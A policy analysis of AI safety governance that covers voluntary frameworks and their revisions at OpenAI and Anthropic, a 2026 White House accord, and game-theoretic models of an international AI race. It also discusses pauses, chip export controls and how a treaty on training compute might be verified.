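OpenAI announced the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it and that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. The clause does have one advantage over an absolute promise, which a company may abandon altogether if it becomes too hard to keep. Under the clause, OpenAI has at least committed to admitting the change and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

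Softer wording can also let a company avoid its commitments. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model only if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

A company can also rewrite its policy just as the strictest rules begin to apply. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had no detailed plan for models with Critical capability, and the company expected to update it before any model reached that level. In August 2026, shortly after finding that Astra might have done so, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The threshold still had some effect, since OpenAI held back Astra and strengthened its monitoring.

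### Anthropic's promise to halt alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks, and for more than two years it included a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable, and that sentence makes no exception for what competitors do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the safety and security measures required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it fell short.

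Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to stopping by itself whenever its safeguards fall behind. Its new structure opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own part consists mainly of a roadmap of safety goals, reports on the risks of its models, and rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

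The policy's stated reason is that if one company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional. The commenter added that if Anthropic had meant to stop only when others accepted equivalent policies, it could have said so from the beginning.

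Anthropic announced the change publicly and presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Transparency is useful, but unlike a promise to stop, it leaves Anthropic free to continue after an outside reviewer points out that a model is too dangerous. The old promise lasted 29 months, so anyone who thought it made a law unnecessary no longer has that reason.

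Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer after the change, so a company can pause briefly without having promised to. A promise matters more when stopping is expensive and the company would like to continue, which is also when it has the most reason to rewrite its policy.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed voluntary commitments in 2023, were not among the signatories.

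*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the accord calls for. The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company should have | Deadline |
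|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and measures to stop unintended hacking | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
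| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is a better design than the 2023 commitments because each company now has dates to meet and somebody outside the company will check its controls. Anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by the end of December, so embarrassment alone may make the companies keep that part of the promise.

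It will be harder to tell whether an audit is any good. An auditor who starts in December may have to wait until the end of January for minimum standards to check against, and those standards will be the company's own. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually fix this. Auditors will report their findings to the board committee. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, wants them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

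The accord states no consequence for a company that ignores it or misses the deadline. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might still face action under consumer-protection law.

The accord's four layers also never require a company to stop. If an auditor finds that the controls on a model do not work, the company should fix them but can keep training in the meantime, so the accord could make companies more careful without slowing the race.

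The accord's supporters disagree about what should follow. Its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that David Sacks, who had opposed a government approval process for AI models, welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". If officials treat the accord as a reason not to legislate, it could leave the public less protected than if nobody had signed anything.

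### The steps Anthropic has taken alone

Anthropic has gone further than the accord asks. In November, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company. Their employee-like access should let them see decisions as people make them, whereas a periodic auditor may see only what the company has prepared. Anthropic's only measure that directly limits speed is a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

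Amodei describes these actions as first steps towards following his proposed law voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time. For now, Anthropic can end them as easily as it ended its promise to halt. This is a bigger problem for the internal waiting period than for the evaluators. If Anthropic sent the evaluators away, outsiders would probably notice and draw their own conclusions, but a company could shorten a waiting period much more quietly unless the evaluators were there to report it.

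The company hopes that others will copy it, a process Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". To encourage this, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can sometimes have the same effect.

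Amodei has an interest in believing this, since it justifies his company's building the frontier models it warns against. Still, the spread of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had one by March 2025. Pause commitments fit it less well. Several companies also adopted conditions for halting development, but the four leading ones later weakened or dropped them. Competition for staff and reputation seems to spread practices that companies can adopt without serious disadvantage, but it has not yet preserved one that could make a company lose its lead.

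### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1989, the US chemical manufacturers' trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of codes on safety and pollution that its members had to adopt. The industry needed to restore public trust after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984.

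King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had made its members cleaner by comparing them with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions figures that US factories must report by law. They found no sign that membership had sped up improvement, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong.

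King and Lenox's preferred explanation is opportunism. All members benefit from the programme's good name, including those that do little to earn it. Without explicit sanctions, each firm can free-ride on the others' expensive improvements.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Six companies signed the White House accord, and journalists and researchers watch all of them closely, whereas a minor chemical firm could go unnoticed in a large association. Firms also chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. But King and Lenox had an advantage over the AI studies because they could measure emissions, which a law made firms disclose in a standard form. Wang's team, METR and the Midas Project could mostly assess only what AI companies chose to publish. A member of Responsible Care might well have looked better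 than a firm outside the programme if judged by its published policies.

### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures can start quickly. The first safety framework came out in September 2023, when almost nobody had tried to write down which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. Eighteen months later, twelve companies had published frameworks. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors about three months after signing.

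Companies can also correct mistakes in their voluntary commitments. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, one of them about how to recognise AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic clarified both in version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, and by 8 July it was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A legislature would struggle to revise a statute that often, and a badly chosen legal threshold could remain in force for years. This flexibility is most valuable for technical details, but it is most dangerous for the duty to stop, since it also allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to halt.

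Public scoring may add some pressure. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the institute's survey at first, but that more than half answered the latest one. He also said the survey was influencing discussions inside companies. Answering a survey takes little effort, however, and the same index recorded the retreat from pause commitments.

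Perhaps the strongest argument for voluntary commitments is that they can become law. Legislators find it easier to require something that several companies already do, because its cost is known and it is clearly feasible. Anthropic notes in its policy proposal that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its existing practices meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company could build much of that document from the framework it had written voluntarily.

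A law that builds on company policies can also inherit their weaknesses. California's statute requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developer decides much of what goes into it. If a company removes a promise to stop from its framework, it may also remove its legal duty to stop. To prevent this, legislators would have to set the conditions for stopping in the law itself.

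## Why one country's restraint can fail: the race between states

A US law could hold every American frontier developer to the same limit, but it would not bind Chinese developers. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Leading senators of both parties have also warned against falling behind China.

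Such warnings imply that the United States should race no matter what China does. Whether that is right depends on how much a government expects to gain from winning and how likely it thinks the winner is to lose control of its AI.

### Victory, defeat and catastrophe

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models two states that can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*, because the winner uses its AI to take something from the loser. With probability *p*, the winner loses control of its AI, and both states suffer a catastrophe worth −*D*. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither races, both get 0.

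The table gives the expected results for state A. In the last two columns, *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

| What happens | Expected result for A | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A races | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −*pD* | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only B races | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −1.4 | −2.6 |

A does better by racing alone than by mutual restraint if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which simplifies to *p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*). When *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10 percent. If *p* is below the threshold, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by racing whatever B does. They are in a stag hunt if *p* is above it, and A then prefers to hold back if B does.

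The threshold depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is compared with defeat. It is 50 percent if the two are equally bad, and 1 percent if human extinction is 99 times as bad as defeat. The writer Hunter Ash argues that states could deter each other from building superintelligence only if the risk were well above 50 percent, because a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. In this model, the threshold is that high only for a government that considers extinction no worse than losing to its rival.

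A stag hunt can still end in a race. If B races, A does better by racing too, because the danger exists either way and A might at least win. A should therefore hold back only if the probability that B will do the same is above (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*). This required probability is 44 percent when *p* is 20 percent, 81 percent when *p* is 12 percent, and close to 100 percent when *p* is just above the 10 percent threshold. Governments that consider the danger only slightly too high would need excellent verification that their rivals are holding back.

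### How much the assumptions matter

Defeat might be much worse than victory is good, for example if the winner destroyed the loser's political system. This doesn't change the 10 percent threshold, because a state that races alone cannot be beaten. But it makes trusting the rival more dangerous. If defeat is twice as bad as victory is good and *p* is 20 percent, A must be 55 percent sure that B will hold back, up from 44 percent.

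Unequal odds don't change the threshold either, but they can make the leading state uninterested in an agreement. Suppose A would win a race three times out of four. If *p* is below about 5 percent, A would rather both states race than both hold back. A government that is confident of its lead and thinks the risk is low therefore has nothing to gain from a treaty, even if its rival would comply.

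The model also uses the same *p* for one racer as for two, but a state with no competitor could take more care. If *p* were 8 percent for one racer and 12 percent for two, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone would be fairly safe. If a second racer raised the risk to 20 percent, A would do better to let B win than to race too.

The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's uncontrolled AI could cause one too, holding back would be the best choice at high levels of risk, even against a rival that raced. The essay also simplifies by valuing mutual restraint at 0, which leaves out what both states would lose by delaying the benefits of safe AI. One reader pointed out that leaders may hope AI will greatly extend their own lives, which would make them more eager to build it soon.

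The most doubtful assumption is that both governments assign the same value to *p*. Suppose A puts it at 20 percent and B at 5 percent, and both consider catastrophe nine times as bad as defeat. B races whatever A does. A would prefer mutual restraint but cannot get it, so A races too. Only a higher estimate of the danger by B, or a penalty for racing, would help.

Scientists on the atomic bomb project faced a similar question when they feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, they calculated that the chance was small. There is no comparable calculation for superintelligence, so governments have to rely on judgement and may differ widely. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more, but they run companies and do not decide national policy. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech,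 which reveals little about how likely he thinks it is. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. Whatever the true risk is, a government that holds this view is in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

So far the states have been equally capable or have differed only in their odds. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. Because a state that pauses can still win, pausing in this model means taking every precaution, which is a weaker restraint than the moratorium on superintelligence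 that the paper discusses.

A safe win is worth 1. The harm from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale, so a harm of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. This harm and the size of the lead determine which of four "worlds" the two states end up in. The ranges below come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, for a winner-takes-all race that the better-placed state usually wins. With the lead in the last column, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

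| World | What is stable | Cost of catastrophe, equal states | Cost of catastrophe, clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is a stag hunt. Subversion appears only when one state is well ahead. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the state that is behind has little chance unless it takes fewer precautions.

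Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 2. If both states pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 percent. The leader could race too, but it would then face a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so it does better to keep pausing. The leader's restraint doesn't persuade the laggard to pause, but it does lower the total risk of catastrophe to about 6 percent, from 15 percent if both raced.

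Restraint is easier when winning matters less. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 0.8, half the previous threshold. More uncertainty about who would win has a similar effect, because neither side can count on winning by speeding up.

These figures depend on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They also assume that both states consider a catastrophe equally bad and choose only once, so a leader cannot pause, see that the laggard is racing and reverse its decision.

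Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see AI as a serious danger, which would make a stable pause more likely. Their evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley Park, and President Biden's executive order of the same year, which required developers to share safety test results. But President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office, and his administration's AI plan is called "Winning the Race". Official concern can therefore fall with a change of government, even though expert concern has grown since 2023.

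### Deploying before the rival does

According to the models above, the prospect of a large enough catastrophe should frighten both sides into stopping. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first posted December 2025), Tan reaches the opposite conclusion for a race that is already under way. Tan considers two states close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of mental work that people can. Each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so.

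In the notation used above, a state that deploys first gives up *I* to do so, then wins a prize *V* if it keeps control or suffers *D* if it does not. Its expected result is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*. In a winner-takes-all race, the other state gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe, so its expected result is −*pD*. The −*pD* terms cancel when a state compares the two results, so deploying first is better whenever (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

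For example, let *p* be 20 percent, *V* 5, *D* 20 and *I* 1. Deploying first is worth −1, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −4. A rational state therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose. If *D* doubles to 40, the values fall to −5 and −8, and the state still deploys.

Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this behaviour the "suicide region". In the example, a state deploys first for any prize above 1.25, but the gamble is worth taking for its own sake only if the prize is above 6.25. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 11.25 and leaves the first unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

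A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own risk of losing control at 20 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, deploying first appears to cut the risk by 20 percentage points. With *D* at 20, that reduction is worth an extra 4 (0.2 × 20). Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the governments most afraid of catastrophe could be the most eager to deploy. AI companies use the same reasoning when they describe staying ahead as a safety measure.

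The disagreement with the stag hunt arises because the models make different assumptions about the rival. In the essay's table, *D* also cancels out if B is certain to race, so it affects A's decision only when B might hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the choice before a race begins in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. By Tan's account, they find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that adding cumulative risks to a race model could make cooperation possible. Tan's result is therefore a reason to reach an agreement before each side assumes the other will deploy.

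Tan proposes two ways to shrink the suicide region. A regulator could make the first deployer post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. For the deployer's incentives to match society's, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, which Tan concedes is impossible when *D* is global ruin. Alternatively, states could promise to share the benefits. If the follower were sure of getting half, no state would gain by being first. But a state would have to trust that a rival with superintelligence would keep that promise.

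### Breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which has reportedly been influential in US policy circles, contains the best-known argument against relying on a treaty. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he calls hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that it could bring military dominance. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break an agreement by starting a secret crash programme, and would fear that the other already had.

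Aschenbrenner compares this with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A country that secretly built more would still have faced retaliation, so it had little to gain by cheating. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be similarly unstable.

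Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 deaths, and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI systems would do decades of military research in a few years.

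He proposes instead that the United States and its allies keep a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. They could use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. Once it was clear that China would lose the race, they would offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI and not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for nonproliferation and safety rules.

The breakout argument is strongest when governments think the winner would probably stay in control. If a government believed that a secret crash programme had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and weighed that outcome as in the essay's example, success would not be worth the risk. The government would still worry about a less cautious rival. Aschenbrenner is right that governments will notice the prize as well as the danger, but whether the prize outweighs the danger depends on *W*, *D* and *p*,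 and he does not show that it always does.

### Is there a race worth winning?

Some critics accept much of this picture but still think racing is a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They then argue that two of these payoffs are too high.

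The payoff of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because haste increases several separate dangers. Alignment research might stop an AI system from seizing power, but it would not stop a dictator from misusing an obedient system or a frightened rival from starting a war to prevent defeat. AI could also help locate nuclear submarines, which would weaken deterrence by making a first strike look more feasible. A state that refuses to slow down gains little from safety tests, since it would carry on after a bad result.

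The lower number makes a race less attractive, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second revision changes the game by cutting the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. A country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival, and that lead would be hard to keep. AI companies cannot yet prevent a determined state from stealing their models, and a country about to lose could sabotage the leader's data centres or even attack them. A very fast race also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country gains an advantage.

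Racing alone and mutual restraint now have the same payoff, 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this holds only narrowly. A state still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing against a racing rival, so even a slight doubt about the rival's restraint would tip it towards racing. The two authors intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If that pushed the payoff of racing alone below 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

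Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country's behaviour affects its rival's. If the United States races, China has more reason to think it must race too. In mid-2025, they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has since announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. However, a company's plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the situation supporters of racing think the United States is in.

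Arbel and Tokson doubt that any country can win the military AI race, because it has no clear end point like the Moon landing. A leading country could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, crippling the rival's research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson want officials to say so openly if this is what they mean by winning.

They also argue that a leader's progress helps its competitors advance. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept quiet about how the model worked. But the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Competitors also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models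 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Arbel and Tokson attribute these to factories and manufacturing experience, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. AI that improves itself might also produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. That view was easier to defend in May 2026 than it is now, because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which shows that the feedback is already substantial. However, a follower could benefit from the same feedback once its own models were good enough.

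If the critics are right that victory brings less than its supporters expect, *W* is smaller and restraint is easier. In the essay's example, halving *W* while keeping *D* the same lowers the threshold from 10 to about 5 percent. Governments' beliefs also matter. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can start one, since each country takes the other's investments as a sign of hostile intent and responds with its own.

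### One country slows down

The models so far treat restraint as a single decision, but a country that slowed down would also need to know how long it could safely wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by adopting the leader's discoveries.

If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because copying gets harder as there is less left to copy. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind and at first gains about 17 points a month, 13 of them from the leader's discoveries. By the time the gap is 50 points, it gains only about 7 points a month from the leader, and near the end it depends almost entirely on its own research. If it kept its initial speed, it would catch up in six months.

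The 12 months is an input to the simulation. Gan takes this figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates that the follower must get about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader to fit them. Nobody has measured this share for China or any other country. If the follower relied more on its own research, the leader would have less time.

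A leader can slow down and keep its lead as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower could by itself. In the simulation, it would need to spend only about 0.85 percent of its computing power on making its models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. At that minimum, though, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, so the leader has no time to respond to a surprise.

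Gan then estimates the risk of catastrophe during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The follower races throughout.

| What the leading country does | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the other's danger | Global risk if both countries' programmes run to the end |
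|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the chips to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with models that are some months old | 87% | 97% |

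The risk ceiling and the use of older models both raise the global risk in the middle column, although they would reduce the leader's own risk if there were no follower. The ceiling would lower that risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the use of older models would lower it to 68 percent. But both policies slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when its AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up with an equally powerful system and less safety research. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

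The rule about older models resembles the waiting period in Amodei's proposed US law. Gan's result is a reason to examine how such a wait would work in a race with a foreign competitor, and to consider slowing down earlier and more evenly. It does not show that Amodei's proposed wait would do harm.

The percentages describe a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. The 75 percent risk from an unrestrained takeoff is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and several other inputs are assumptions. The results also depend on how the race ends and how long the takeoff lasts. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against its AI. Without that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. If the takeoff lasted 36 months, the best-timed pause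 by the leader would leave a risk of 49 percent instead of 29.

### Widening the lead with chip controls

A country that can pause only for as long as its lead allows can try to lengthen that lead. The United States has tried to do this by restricting what China can buy. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), controls on chip-making equipment began as early as 2019. The United States added controls on AI chips in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years. In January 2025, the Biden administration capped exports of computing power to most other countries, but the United States has since withdrawn those caps.

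Anthropic wants to go further. In two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies could secure a commanding lead if they tightened controls on advanced chips, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and adopted AI faster themselves. It expects China to be competitive near the frontier if they don't. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from these measures.

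The controls appear to have an effect. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that chip bans, not money, are a problem for his company. He has also said that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. The lack of advanced equipment has kept China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, at an older generation of technology for years.

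People also evade the controls or adapt to them. David Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that chip smuggling and loopholes in the export rules were signs that a great deal of advanced US AI technology had got out. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese laboratories have responded by making their models more efficient. Aschenbrenner, who supports the controls, argued in 2024 that SMIC's older technology was good enough for training powerful AI. He thought China could still catch up by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms.

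Gan's simulation suggests how much such measures might delay the follower. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the flow of discoveries from the leader, a stand-in for better security at AI companies, lengthens it to 14.9 months. If the leader uses all the extra time for a longer pause, the global risk falls from 29 to 24 percent with the research cut and to 18 percent with better security. Better security has the larger effect mainly because Gan tests a deeper cut. In a simpler calculation with constant research speeds, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or the flow of discoveries adds about 0.6 months. Gan leaves out what the measures would cost and whether they are feasible.

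The extra time is useful only if the leader spends it on safety. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both present a lead as a way to make AI safer, but a government that believes it is in a race may prefer to keep the whole lead. The controls can also make the other side less willing to hold back. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause when catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If one of them gains the clear lead shown in their table, the mutual pause is no longer stable, because cutting corners becomes the laggard's best chance of winning. The laggard then races while the leader still pauses, so the risk is lower than if both raced.

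Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once China is certain to lose the race, but China might take drastic action at that point instead of accepting. Tan expects that a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of sabotage or a military strike at the same stage. If the United States made the offer earlier, China would have more to lose from such a gamble, but the United States would have a smaller lead to bargain with.

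Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the US lead, and he does not treat that lead as a substitute for an agreement with China. A longer lead would give the United States more time to react if China broke the agreement. But it would also give China a reason to suspect that the agreement was meant to keep it in second place.

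## What makes an agreement between rival states hold

Two rival countries can slow down for longer together than either could alone, because a country that slows down alone can wait only until its rival catches up. But each needs to know that the other has really slowed down. A working agreement therefore needs a limit, checks that reveal a breach while there is still time to respond, and a credible response to cheating. Every member must also be better off inside the agreement than outside it.

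### Choosing a limit

States usually limit things they can count, so most proposed AI treaties set a ceiling on training compute. That ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 2,900 chips 100 days. If better algorithms cut the work by two-thirds, about 1,000 chips can train an equally capable model in the same time, and the run stays well below a limit of 10²⁵.

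Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for keeping the threshold up to date. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty on dangerous AI whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think such thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Rivals would struggle to renegotiate a treaty that often, so they would probably have to give the job to a technical body. The European Union has done something similar by letting its AI Office revise the threshold in the AI Act.

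Researchers also disagree about which computing to count. A limit on initial training alone would not cover the reinforcement learning that follows it or the computing a finished model uses to work through a problem.

States could instead limit what models can do, but such a rule would depend on tests that are easy to dispute. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A government that wanted to keep developing a model could therefore challenge every alarming result. Miotti and Wasil propose making developers prove that their models are safe. That would suit a treaty between rivals, because the state with the model has most of the evidence about it, but nobody yet knows how to supply such proof.

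### What inspectors could check

Chips are the best place to start checking compliance. The most advanced ones come from very few factories, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could count chips when they leave the factory and again when they reach a data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide, because 100,000 advanced chips need more than 100 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment. A large training run occupies such a site for weeks. Inspectors could compare the operator's records with the power the chips drew, or repeat part of the training to see whether it gives the recorded result.

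The count would have to be very accurate. If a country owned 5 million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 98 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Chips sold before the agreement, or smuggled since, would be the hardest to trace.

Finding a chip is also easier than finding out what it is doing, because companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Reinforcement learning looks a lot like serving customers, since the model spends much of its time producing answers. A state could therefore run forbidden training in a data centre it had openly declared.

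Algorithms leave almost no physical trace, and a researcher can carry a new one across a border in their head. A finished model is almost as hard to find, since even one with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single hard disk. But a hidden model still needs chips to run, so a limit on computing power would restrict how much work a cheating state could get from it.

### When openness is dangerous

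States could save money by limiting weapons together, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is inspection. A rival must see enough to be sure of compliance, but what it sees may also help it attack. If no level of inspection is informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, both keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

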